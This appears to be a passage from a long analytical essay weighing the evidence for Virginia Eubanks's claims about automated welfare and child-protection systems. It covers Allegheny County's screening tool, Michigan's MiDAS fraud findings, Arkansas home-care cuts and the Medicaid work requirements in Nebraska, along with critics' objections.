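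The table shows the change in the share of investigations that ended in a confirmed finding. As a check, the last column leaves out the two months on either side of the launch, when it is uncertain whether caseworkers were using the tool.

| Group | Main estimate | Without the months around the launch |
|---|---|---|
| All children | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |
| Hispanic | −1.2 points | −1.2 points |
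| Black | −0.8 points | 0.0 points |
| White | −0.5 points, not significant | +1.0 points |

A fall of 0.8 percentage points is about 4 percent of the usual rate, since roughly one investigation in five ends in a confirmed finding. The result for Black children disappears in the second column. Even in the first, the standard errors suggest that the difference between the Black and white estimates could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that these tools did not produce a large increase in confirmed findings against Black families, but weak evidence that they narrowed the gap with white families.

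Results by risk suggest the opposite. Without the tools' own scores, Eiermann built a substitute model that predicted further confirmed findings from a child's age, sex and history with the agency. Among the tenth of children with the highest predicted risk, confirmed findings rose by 2.1 points. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average child under investigation to come from a family on public assistance, and from this Eiermann concluded that the tools increased intervention among poor children.

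That conclusion is an inference. Eiermann measured the effect on high-risk children and showed that more of them were poor, but did not estimate the effect on poor children directly. A family can receive food stamps and be at low risk. The estimates for the ten risk groups also average a rise of about 0.3 points, while the estimate for all children is a fall of 0.8. Separate matching within each group may explain the discrepancy, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact numbers.

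The tools were supposed to prevent repeated maltreatment, but Eiermann found no sign that they did. The share of children with another confirmed finding within 12 months rose by 1.3 percentage points. It rose by the same amount when Eiermann repeated the analysis as if each tool had arrived a year earlier, so the tools probably did not cause the increase. Later findings are also an imperfect measure of failure, because an agency that watches a family more closely may discover more maltreatment.

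In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a newer randomised trial that also tested a score at this stage. It followed 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score with the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

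### Why the findings seem to conflict

The table sets the main studies side by side. "Equal risk" means that the researchers compared families with the same score.

| Study | Comparison | Result by race | Result by level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues, Allegheny hotline | Score alone against staff with the score | Gap of 17.9 points for the score alone, 7.1 with staff | Not the focus |
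| De-Arteaga and colleagues, Allegheny hotline | Before and after | No significant change in the gap | Investigations in the top category rose from 58% to 71% |
| Stanford, first phase, Allegheny hotline | Before and after | Smaller gap in case openings | No overall rise in investigations |
| Stanford, second phase, Allegheny hotline | Before and after, adjusted | Gap in investigations down 32%, not marked significant | More investigations at high risk, fewer at low risk |
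| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny hotline | Black and white families, before and after | Raw gap down 19%; at equal risk, down 46% | Largest rise at the highest scores |
| Grimon and Mills, Colorado hotline | Randomised | Smaller gap at low risk, but only 170 Black children | No rise at high scores |
| Eiermann, investigations in 121 counties | Matched cases, before and after | Fewer confirmed findings for Black and Hispanic children | Confirmed findings up 2.1 points in the highest-risk tenth |
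| Baron and colleagues, investigations in one county | Randomised | No evidence of a wider gap | More foster placements at the highest risk |

Most of the apparent conflict over race arises because critics and the county measure different things. Critics usually cite the results the score would produce on its own, while the county cites the results of staff decisions made with it. The county also tends to quote gaps at equal risk, which fell by more than the raw gap. The 17.9-point figure is a hypothetical raw gap across all scores, and the 1.8-point figure is an actual gap among families who scored 19 or 20, so both can be correct.

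Studies of Allegheny County conflict more genuinely over what happened after investigations began. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that case openings rose by 8.8 points after the launch, while the second Stanford evaluation found that they fell by 8 points. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods. Case openings also fell for abuse reports, which the AFST did not affect, so the fall in the Stanford study probably came from other policy changes. The county now calls the evidence on case openings inconclusive. Because before-and-after comparisons can produce opposite results on this outcome, their results on the racial gap also deserve some caution.

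The trials give better evidence of cause, but none took place in Allegheny County. The Colorado county is 92 percent white and richer than the country as a whole, while half of Allegheny's neglect reports involve a Black child. The Colorado staff also had no default to override, unlike Allegheny's. Nobody has run a randomised trial of the AFST itself, and Allegheny says it chose not to mainly because of practical difficulties.

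### Race, poverty and the families outside the data

Eubanks's argument about race is weakest as a claim that introducing a score makes agencies investigate Black families more than they otherwise would. None of these studies found that the racial gap in decisions widened, and several found that it narrowed, though the clearest narrowing comes from a paper by two of the tool's developers. Her concern about the tool itself is better supported. The AFST gave Black children high scores more often, and only staff discretion prevented a much larger gap in investigations. A county that reduced that discretion, or lost the people who know how to use it, could not rely on these reassuring results.

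The evidence supports Eubanks's claim about poverty more strongly than her claim about race, partly because of how the racial gap closed. In Allegheny County, the score led staff to investigate more of the high-scoring white families whom they had previously been more likely to leave alone. Because the scores draw on public records, many of these families are likely to be poor. The apparent progress on race may therefore reflect more intervention in poor families. Eiermann's results and the rise in foster placements at the highest scores in Northampton County fit this reading. The Colorado trial does not, because staff there did not focus more on high-scoring families.

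The evidence on poverty is also thinner than the evidence on race. None of the Allegheny studies compares overall investigation rates for poorer and better-off families before and after the AFST. De-Arteaga and colleagues came closest, and found that staff were about as likely to investigate top-scoring families in poor neighbourhoods as in richer ones. Staff therefore did not excuse wealthier families with high scores, but the finding doesn't show how many poor families got high scores, which is where Eubanks locates the problem. More intervention could also be right if poor children were in more danger, and the fall in later reports in Northampton County suggests that some of it helped.

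All of these studies begin with a report to the agency, so they miss any changes in behaviour before that report. A mother who avoids a public drug clinic because she fears the record will count against her appears in the data, if at all, with no history of treatment. Her score may be lower as a result, and a researcher would take this as a sign of lower risk. Robin Frank, the family lawyer in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that some clients had asked whether the system was watching them because they used public assistance.

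Dalton has voiced a similar fear, telling the Associated Press that she opposed giving parents their scores because it might discourage them from seeking services they need. In Colorado, Larimer County planned to share scores with families if it adopted its tool, and Douglas County officials said they would share them on request. Researchers could measure the effect Eubanks fears by comparing how many families use clinics and benefits before and after they learn that their records are used to calculate a score.

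## Do other American systems show the same failures?

Eubanks expected agencies to test automated systems on welfare recipients and then extend them to programmes such as unemployment insurance. Michigan had already done this by the time her book came out. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for people who had claimed too much and decided whether they had committed fraud.

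### Fraud findings in Michigan

Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 percent, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). Recovering overpayments was one way to raise money.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of how the software worked. Employers report wages by the quarter, but people claim benefits by the week, so MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. For example, a worker might earn $650 a week for four weeks, lose the job, and properly claim benefits for the other nine weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would treat the $2,600 reported by the employer as $200 a week for 13 weeks, so the worker would seem to have hidden income in each of the nine weeks on benefits.

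The software then sent a questionnaire to the person's online account, which someone who had stopped claiming had little reason to check. If the person didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS made a finding of fraud. The state could demand the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a person who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000. It collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the $52 million system's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

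*State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (Michigan Public, 2017) reports that Michigan's automated unemployment claims system wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, an error rate of 93 percent. *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) gives a similar figure of 92 percent, but this is weaker evidence. It comes from a state audit that found only 8 percent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, and people who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given proper notice, so many of the accused missed the deadline to appeal.

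Claimants sued in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive money from the state, and the attorney general settled for $20 million that October, according to Michigan Public (2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024. By then the state had acknowledged that MiDAS had accused about 40,000 people, but only about 8,100 appeared to qualify for payment, according to news coverage in the AI Incident Database. The others had not had money or property seized during the period the settlement covered. Divided equally, the $20 million would give each qualifying person about $2,470 before lawyers' fees.

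Dedyaev uses MiDAS as the main example of a "ratchet", and argues that one administrative decision turned the system on but reversing it took nine years. This conflates two delays. The wholly automatic findings ended in August 2015, less than two years after they began, while compensation took most of a decade. Dedyaev is more persuasive on why such systems spread. An agency can count the fraud it has detected and put the total in its next budget request, but nobody can count the hardship that a well-run benefit prevented.

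The agency later had a different problem, a backlog of fraud investigations. Between January 2020 and December 2022 it opened 2.1 million investigations and closed 72.7 percent of them, partly by using rules in MiDAS, according to an audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some 800,000 were still open, and the agency had paid nothing in nearly 80 percent of these. Criminals targeted unemployment programmes heavily during the pandemic, so many of the claims may have been false. But honest claimants in the backlog were waiting for money and had no decision to appeal against.

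### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Unlike MiDAS, which was used to accuse people of breaking the rules, the software in Arkansas set how much home care disabled people received. The state pays for carers who help them wash, dress and eat, so that they can live at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to set the weekly hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services then adopted a formula. The nurse still asked the questions, but software used the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours that the nurse could not change. Under this system, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

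The department argued that a formula would be more consistent than nurses, much as Allegheny County argued about its hotline staff. But consistency is only useful if the formula measures need. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and that the nurse could not explain why.

The explanation came out only because Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. The lawsuit showed that the software did not count cerebral palsy properly and that the vendor had used a version that left out diabetes. The mistakes affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. None of them could have identified the error in an appeal without access to the formula.

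The courts ruled on whether the department had given proper notice, not on the quality of the formula. A federal judge found in 2016 that the department's notices did not properly explain the cuts. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the formula because the department had probably adopted it without telling the public what it was changing. A lower court barred the formula for the same reason in 2018, and the state introduced a different method the next year. An agency could have defended the same faulty formula against that claim by announcing it correctly.

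### Medicaid renewals after the pandemic

During the pandemic, states kept almost everyone on Medicaid without checking whether they still qualified. The checks resumed in spring 2023. By September 2024 more than 25 million people had lost coverage, according to the health-policy research organisation KFF, 69 percent of them for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form. Some of those people had moved or found other insurance and had no reason to reply, so not all of them were removed by mistake.

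Federal rules require a state to try to renew each person's Medicaid coverage using data it already has before it sends a form. In 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees Medicaid, found that software in about 30 states was checking whole households instead of individuals. Children can qualify at higher incomes than their parents. When the data showed that a child qualified but a parent did not, the software treated the whole household as unconfirmed and sent a form. If the form didn't come back, the child lost coverage too. CMS told the states to stop these terminations and restore coverage to the people affected, who numbered nearly 500,000, many of them children.

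This was a coding error in a process designed to save people paperwork by renewing their Medicaid from existing data. When the process worked, it kept far more people covered than the error removed. KFF found that about 61 percent of the people who kept Medicaid were renewed this way.

Nebraska did relatively well. An official told the state's Medicaid advisory committee that 49 percent of Medicaid coverage losses there were for failure to respond, compared with about 70 percent elsewhere, according to Nebraska DHHS, the state's health department. The official took comfort that few of these people came back. That would be reassuring if they had found other insurance, but less so if Eubanks is right that most people told they are ineligible don't try again.

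### The Medicaid work requirement

In 2025 Congress added a Medicaid requirement that is much harder to verify. From 1 January 2027, states must require certain adults aged 19 to 64 to show that they work, study, volunteer or take part in a work programme. Most must show either 80 hours a month or a monthly income of $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Parents of children aged 13 or under, people in drug or alcohol programmes and people who are "medically frail" are among those exempt, according to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*.

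The state should begin the check without involving the person. It must first use reliable information to which it "has access or should have access", according to the rule quoted in NASDDDS's *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals*. To find medically frail people, it can search their Medicaid claims for certain diagnoses and treatments. Nebraska's list of qualifying diagnosis codes is 290 pages long, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*. If the state finds neither enough work nor an exemption, it sends a notice and the person has 30 days to prove one or the other.

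A state will know least about first-time applicants, because it has no claims showing that they are ill. It can accept their word in such cases, but according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it can generally do so only once while a person stays enrolled. After that, the person must produce documents. Cash earnings and unpaid care for a neighbour may leave no record in any database.

States also look for proof of work in commercial employment databases, which Hartly (2025) examines in *Got Your (Work) Number* for the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group. CMS's *Pledges from Medicaid Tech Companies* lists Equifax, Experian and Argyle among the suppliers, along with Deloitte and Optum. CMS also offers a federal verification tool called Emmy, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS finalizes framework for Medicaid work rules*. A person can therefore avoid the paperwork if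 a credit bureau or payroll company already holds the right record, which supports Eubanks's point about surveillance even when the check helps the person.

Most states are adapting the systems they have, and a few plan to use artificial intelligence, according to KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*. Deloitte is the most common supplier, and 25 states have awarded it contracts for eligibility systems worth at least $6 billion (WUSF, 2025). States had expected to spend between $3 million and $10 million each to set up the new checks, and ten vendors pledged $600 million in discounts and free services, according to Fierce Healthcare's *10 Medicaid vendors pledge $600M in discounted, free services*. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* cites an estimate of at least $20 million for changes to Iowa's Medicaid system and nearly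 $6 million for two changes in Wisconsin.

### First results from Nebraska

Nebraska began applying Medicaid work rules eight months early, to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing members from July. About 70,000 people there are subject to the rules. The state runs its own eligibility system but budgeted $8.2 million over two years for contractors to carry out these and other Medicaid changes, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). The governor said the state would not add staff, and in July he froze hiring across the government.

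A Nebraska health department spokesperson told NPR that the launch of the state's Medicaid work reporting requirement had been "very successful". Joan Alker drew the opposite conclusion from the state's first figures in *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026). Both cite state data, and their figures are compatible.

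| | New applicants | Existing members |
|---|---|---|
| Met the requirement or qualified for an exemption (applicants); kept cover (members) | 86% | 93% |
| Share of refusals or losses attributed to missing information | 84% | 92% |

If the two rows describe the same people, about seven members in every 100 lost cover, and six of those seven had not supplied the information requested. Applicants failed about twice as often as members, which is to be expected if the state holds less data about them. The true result for applicants may be worse. Alker counted at least 1,090 people who had lost or been refused cover, and a further 4,434 applicants whom the state did not enrol for "any other reason". The state had not said whether those reasons included paperwork.

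The 92 percent figure shows how people lost cover, but not how many of them should have kept it. Someone with no job and no exemption has nothing to send in, and would also be counted as failing to provide information. To estimate how many had met the rule, the state would have to contact a sample of those who lost cover.

There are reasons to think that many had. Of the 2,449 members renewed because of work or another qualifying activity, 97 percent qualified through their income, which a state can usually confirm from wage data. Few qualified by documenting hours of study or volunteering. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* reports that in September 2025, before the new rule, the state completed 88 percent of its successful renewals from existing data, and procedural reasons accounted for 53 percent of losses. The two periods cover different groups of people, but the increase in the procedural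 share from 53 to 92 percent suggests that the data used to confirm income are much less useful for confirming an exemption.

NPR describes a man whom the exemptions seem to cover. Eli McCreary of Omaha, then 64, had diabetes and chronic lung disease and had just learned he had kidney cancer when a hospital told him he was no longer insured. He says a call-centre representative told him he had not met his work requirement. He cancelled a scan and lost the month he had spent waiting for a specialist. The rule calls for states to check their own records for such conditions before asking the patient for anything.

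An earlier Medicaid work requirement in Arkansas removed 18,000 people in about a year before a court stopped it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Nebraska will enact Medicaid work rules*. Families USA's *Nebraska’s Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* reports that Arkansas planned to start checks for its new requirement in July 2026 but remove no one until January. This gives officials a chance to find out whom their data miss before anyone loses treatment. Montana was also due to start in July, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicaid Work Rules*.

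On 13 November 2026, CMS offered every state a similar trial period. Until 30 June 2027, states may assess people under the rule without denying or ending coverage for anyone who fails only the work test. CMS urged them to test how their systems handle "missing, outdated, or conflicting information". Galewitz (2026) reports in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that states have until 11 December to decide whether to do this. Casolo (2026) reported in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* that, as of 20 November, four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to use the delay.

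It is uncertain how many people will eventually lose Medicaid. In June, CMS expected 2.3 million people to lose it in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that, while the Urban Institute, a research organisation, projected between 4.9 and 10.1 million for 2028, according to The Washington Times (2026). Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the policy will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. That figure is not directly comparable, because some people who lose Medicaid get insurance elsewhere. Democrats, who won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, have said they will try to repeal the changes, but President Trump could veto a repeal.

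### Family scores in New York City and Oregon

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a predictive risk model since 2018 to identify children at high risk of severe harm. The Markup revealed in 2025 that the model uses 279 variables and that its developers built it from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended with severe harm to a child. Severe harm is closer to what a child-protection agency cares about than removal to foster care, which Allegheny County's model predicts. But the agency can still record only the harm it learns about.

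Many of the inputs to New York's system resemble those Eubanks objected to in Pittsburgh. According to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), they include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood, its "financial resource management" and whether a parent was abused as a child. Earlier contact with ACS counts even if investigators found nothing.

ACS replies that the model only helps it choose which cases its staff should review and makes no final decisions. MiDAS, by contrast, issued penalties before any staff member had looked at the case. But staff review does not establish whether the model selects the right families for extra scrutiny. The agency's own technical audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups" in the scores, which ACS attributes partly to real differences between the groups and partly to bias. As in Allegheny County, the effect on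 families depends on how staff use the scores, and the reporting does not establish how many reviews or removals the New York model has changed. The city has meanwhile gone from one child protection algorithm to six.

Oregon's Department of Human Services had used a screening tool inspired by Allegheny's since 2018. In June 2022, a few weeks after covering the Carnegie Mellon research on racial disparities in Pittsburgh, the Associated Press reported that the department would drop the tool at the end of the month. Hotline staff switched to structured decision-making, in which they work through a fixed set of questions about the present report. Officials said they wanted to reduce disparities. The decision shows that an agency can withdraw such a tool without a court order, but it is not evidence that the tool had made disparities worse or that the new questions reduced them.

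### Where automation brought people in

The free school meals programme relies on the same kind of record matching that Michigan used in 1976 to look for welfare fraud. Since 2004 federal law has required states to phase in a system that compares their SNAP records with school enrolment lists to find children who should eat free. The school enrols those children without an application, so their parents do not have to know that the programme exists or tell a school secretary that they are poor. Congress later set states a target of reaching 95 percent of children in SNAP households this way.

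The match can also go wrong, for example when two lists spell a child's name differently or a family has moved. If the computer misses a child, the parents can still apply on paper, so the child is no worse off than before. If it matches the wrong child, that child gets free lunches by mistake.

Many states now use Medicaid records in the same way, and other programmes use the results. Since 2024, participating states have sent $120 for groceries each summer to most children who qualify through such matches, again without an application. But every later benefit depends on the first one. When a family loses SNAP over a missing document, its children may also drop out of the match, and the parents may not know that they now have to apply for the meals.

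States renew Medicaid from existing data on the same principle, and they use the same method to check the work requirement. All three search records for proof that somebody qualifies, but they differ in what happens when the search finds nothing. Suppose 1,000 people on Medicaid meet the work rule, the state's data confirm 80 percent of them, and 60 percent of the rest manage the paperwork. Then 80 people lose coverage they should have kept. If better data confirmed 95 percent, the number would fall to 20. If the state kept people enrolled until it had evidence against them, the number would fall to zero, but people who did not meet the rule would also stay enrolled if the data did not reveal it.

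| System | When the data are missing or disagree | Who first bears the cost of a mistake | Notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, 2013–15 | Fraud finding after ten days of silence | The claimant | Messages to little-used accounts, so many appeals came too late |
| Arkansas home care, 2016–18 | The formula's hours stand | The disabled person | A right to appeal, but no usable reasons |
| Medicaid work requirement | Refusal or loss of cover after 30 days | The applicant or member | A notice before the loss, and a right to appeal |
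| Medicaid renewal from data | The state sends a form, and a person who doesn't return it loses cover | The state if it renews wrongly, the member if a form goes astray | A notice before the loss, and a right to appeal |
| School meals | The family can still apply | The public, for an extra meal | Little at stake, since the family can decline |

Most of the difference between these systems comes from the default, meaning what happens if the recipient does nothing. An appeal can correct a bad default only for people who receive the notice, understand it and have the time to fight, and in Michigan few did. Dedyaev's test, which is whether the agency or the recipient bears the burden of a false alarm, sorts the systems in nearly the same way. Renewal from data falls on both sides of that test, because it protects the people the software recognises but leaves the rest dependent on the post.

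The favourable default also costs money, and officials can reasonably object to it when the sums are large. A child wrongly matched for free lunches costs a few dollars a day, while a year of Medicaid costs thousands. Federal penalties for overpayment have pushed states towards strictness since the 1970s. This helps to explain why automatic enrolment has gone furthest for lunches, but it does not justify a fraud finding against somebody who has only failed to answer a message.

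### What binds agencies now

Constitutional law gives people the firmest protection, but mostly after the harm is done. *Goldberg v. Kelly* still requires notice and a hearing before an agency ends welfare, and Indiana's highest court has applied it to notices that software produces. In *Cahoo*, the appeals court let claims against Michigan officials proceed because the right to notice and a hearing was already clearly established when they ran MiDAS. The 2022 ruling in Michigan also made it possible to get damages from the state itself. These decisions concern the explanation and the chance to reply, and none of them requires an agency to show that a formula is accurate before using it. The state rulings also bind only their own states.

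Binding federal rules require state Medicaid programs to search existing data first and give 30 days' notice. CMS encourages states to test for missing data but does not require it. Shortly before Nebraska's first removals, a federal judge rejected an attempt by 25 states to block the new requirement, Becker's Payer Issues reported.

A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets safeguards for federal agencies' use of artificial intelligence, but it does not cover the states and counties that run Medicaid, SNAP, unemployment insurance and child protection. It classes a system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or access to services. Federal agencies had a year to test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train staff and offer affected people a human review where appropriate.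 They must stop using any system that falls short unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum's definition of artificial intelligence also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and much of what went wrong in Indiana and Michigan involved software of that kind.

State laws fill some of this gap. Since February 2024, Connecticut has required its agencies to assess artificial intelligence systems for unlawful discrimination before using them, and to publish an inventory of the systems they have. A Texas law in force since 1 January 2026 requires agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an artificial intelligence system, and bars governments from scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithms every year. Those reports list the child-protection models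 but, as Defector points out, do not describe in detail the data behind them or how caseworkers use the results.

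## What are the strongest objections to the argument as a whole?

Most reviewers of *Automating Inequality* accepted Eubanks's reporting but questioned her conclusions. They doubted how far she could generalize from three cases, and how much of the harm she could blame on software.

### Three cases and a national claim

Pacific Standard's reviewer wrote that Eubanks had extrapolated her picture of the digital poorhouse "almost entirely from three detailed case studies", and called the book tentative and preliminary. In a review for EPIC, a community of ethnographers who work in industry, Danya Glabau read the same cases as "bellwethers" of what automation would do to everyone. Michigan's false fraud findings against unemployed workers fit Glabau's reading, but they do not show how common such failures are.

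Eubanks does not claim that her cases are typical. In *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality* (Davidow, Eubanks and McCorduck, 2018), an online discussion of the book, she said she would have picked very different cases for a book of horror stories. She called the systems in Los Angeles and Allegheny County "some of the BEST systems we have". Their designers were mostly open about how the tools worked, kept them under public control and involved some of the people affected. She told Adler-Bell that she thought of Allegheny County as the "worst best-case scenario".

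Arguing from the best cases is a sound way to use a small number of them. If a medicine harms patients even when careful doctors prescribe it, careful prescribing is not enough to make it safe, and showing this does not require a national sample. But the harm in the best cases has to be real, and later evaluations of the AFST did not find that it widened the racial gap in decisions. The cases also have to be the best in a relevant sense. Eubanks judged them by how agencies built and governed the tools, and a less open system could still do more good.

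An earlier study by Dedyaev of thirty American public-sector AI systems found that federal systems were mostly used for control, municipal ones mostly for support, and state ones for a mixture of both. Like Eubanks's three cases, the thirty were not a random sample, but the study suggests that another author could have picked three real cases and written a much more positive book.

### Software or policy?

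All of Eubanks's examples come from the United States, although governments elsewhere are automating too. The sociologist Marion Fourcade (2019) considers this important, and asks in *The Unfeeling State* whether automation is "the real culprit" or whether the blame belongs to the way Americans treat the poor. Sophie Stipes, the disabled six-year-old in Indiana, might not have received her letter in a country where everyone has a right to health care.

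Pacific Standard's reviewer called Indiana's computer system "barely more sophisticated than a ticket dispenser" and window dressing for austerity. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in SIAM News that the failure there seemed "almost entirely organizational" and that the software was just a web form and a standard database.

Jon Lebkowsky concludes that technology in itself is not the problem, and attributes Indiana's failure to mismanagement and to vendors' mistaken assumptions. He worked on eligibility for poverty programmes in Texas in the 1980s and 1990s and used a better system there, an electronic worksheet he describes in the first part of the online discussion, *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality* (Lebkowsky and Davidow, 2018). The state's own developers built it with people who knew the rules, and caseworkers still used their judgement.

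Eubanks replied that she is "deeply suspicious" of blaming people instead of technology, because people design the technology and build their values into it. She compares welfare software to her bricklaying trowels, each shaped for one job. In her view, centuries of punitive policy have shaped the software, so using it for social justice is possible but very hard. The analogy fits Indiana's task queue, which the state chose partly to break the bond between caseworkers and recipients. It fits record matching less well, since Michigan used matching to hunt for fraud and schools now use it to provide free lunches.

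Eubanks's best answer to the austerity objection is the later comparison of Indiana's counties. All the counties shared a governor and benefit programmes, so a statewide policy cannot explain why enrolment fell much further in the counties with the new system. The comparison does not isolate the software's effect, but it shows that the way a state administers a programme can itself cause harm.

In *Let Them Eat Efficiency*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stephanie Wykstra suggests that Eubanks spends little time separating the effects of people from those of technology because she is mainly arguing that efficient tools cannot make up for inadequate help. If so, austerity is part of her thesis rather than an objection to it. This reading fits the Los Angeles case well. But Eubanks also claims that technology often "amplifies or intensifies" hostility to the poor, and that stronger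 claim needs separate evidence for each system.

Fourcade thinks the book also neglects companies' financial motives. She asks what happened to Indiana recipients' data when the state cancelled IBM's contract, and what companies gain from handling such data. If they profit from it, they have a reason to promote these systems even to a generous government.

### Compared with what?

Caseworkers can be prejudiced and inconsistent, so a tool does not have to be perfect to improve on them. Davis saw no clear evidence that the Los Angeles and Allegheny systems did worse than the alternatives, and thought coordinated entry certainly seemed better than what it replaced. Wykstra asked whether Allegheny County could ever satisfy Eubanks that its tool was fairer and more accurate than human judgement alone, or whether Eubanks objects to any algorithm at the hotline, and found no clear answer in the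 book.

Eubanks accepts that biased caseworkers are a real problem. She told CityLab that in many cases automated tools "don't remove bias, but just move it", from frontline staff to data and code that fewer people can see. *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent* (Carrigan, 2019) quotes a passage from her book in which she rejects the idea that human minds are unknowable and machines are transparent. She thinks people can acknowledge their prejudices and work through them. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who reviewed the book for the online journal Jotwell, liked this idea but wondered if it was "fully convincing, in the fallen world in which we live".

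A rough calculation supports part of Eubanks's reply. She told CityLab that people in Allegheny County are three and a half times as likely to report Black and biracial families as white families. With the AFST in use, staff investigated 50.2 percent of reported Black children and 43.1 percent of reported white children. These figures would make a Black child about 4.1 times as likely as a white child to face an investigation (3.5 × 50.2 ÷ 43.1). If a tool made the two investigation rates equal, a Black child would still be 3.5 times as likely to face one.

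The two sets of figures cover somewhat different groups, and some of the difference in reporting may reflect differences in need. Even so, most of the racial gap seems to arise before anyone runs the AFST. Eubanks is right that the county put its computing effort into a step where it could remove only a small part of the disparity, but this does not make the tool worse than unaided staff.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan proposes a standard that could answer Wykstra's question. In *Algorithmic Realism* (2026), he argues that data scientists should judge an algorithm by what it does once people use it. The usual approach, which he calls "algorithmic formalism", relies on technical measures such as accuracy and fairness scores. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green recalled a project in Memphis to predict which properties needed investment.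 The project's website stopped working soon after the handover because the city could not maintain it. The city also lacked the money to repair or demolish the buildings.

By Green's standard, critics of the Allegheny County model cannot rely on the hypothetical 17.9-point racial gap for the score alone, and defenders cannot rely on the model's accuracy, which does not show that any child is safer. A better test is whether fewer children get hurt when staff can see the score, which the Colorado trial tried to measure. But a count of injuries would leave out other harms that Davis lists, including lost privacy, anger and alienation. He thought Eubanks's cases gave "no reason for confidence" that the benefits to the poor outweigh such harms.

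### What withdrawal would cost

Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) makes the fullest argument for keeping the child-protection tools. It cites hospital records, which the AFST's developers used again in a 2020 study. In that study, 2.0 percent of children in the top 5 percent for risk had a hospital visit for an abuse-related injury, compared with 0.2 percent of those in the bottom half. Visits for cancer did not vary with the score, which suggests that high scorers were not simply children who went to hospital more often.

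The blog also rejects the complaint that the AFST judges parents on things they cannot control, such as mental illness. A condition can put a child at risk whether or not the parent chose it.

A county that stopped using the score would lose whatever staff notice with it and miss without it. The hospital figures do not measure this loss. About 98 of every 100 top-scoring children had no hospital visit for abuse, and screeners without a score can still read the family's records. The first evaluation of the AFST estimated that the number of children staff screened in "accurately" rose from about 358 to 381 a month, and part of this gain faded. A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the agency took further action or received another report within 60 days, so the measure depended partly on the agency's own choices.

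The blog also cited an early estimate that the Colorado tool had reduced injury admissions by 32 percent. The 2026 version of that study estimates the reduction at 21 percent, with considerable uncertainty. If the effect is real, it is large enough that a county should not abandon such a tool lightly.

Eubanks told Adler-Bell that the state has a responsibility to protect children in danger. She objects that one agency is both the provider of last resort and the body that can take a child away. A county could respond by using predictions only to offer help, not to decide whom to investigate. That would remove much of the threat, but it would do nothing for children whose parents refuse the offer, and the case for a risk score is strongest for those children.

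Ending record matching in benefit programmes would do more obvious harm. Parents whose children now get free school meals automatically would once again have to apply, and some would not.

### Support and control in one system

In a 2026 paper, Dedyaev uses six cases, including MiDAS and the AFST, to argue that the same welfare systems contain both support and control. Dedyaev follows each system over time and rates it on features such as the quality of appeals and who bears the consequences of a false alarm.

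The Homelessness Prevention Unit in Los Angeles County, which began in 2021, is the most useful case for testing Eubanks's argument. It uses records from several agencies to predict who is likely to become homeless, so that the county can help them first. If the prediction is wrong, someone may get help they did not need. The software cannot impose a penalty, and a person decides what to do with its output. Dedyaev found no shift towards control over four years, even though money was tight and homelessness was a heated political issue, so a model built on poor people's records does not have to end up punishing them.

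New York's labour department illustrates Dedyaev's point that fraud totals help agencies win political support. The department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure when state auditors asked. Agencies can also publicise prevented homelessness, but only if someone measures it.

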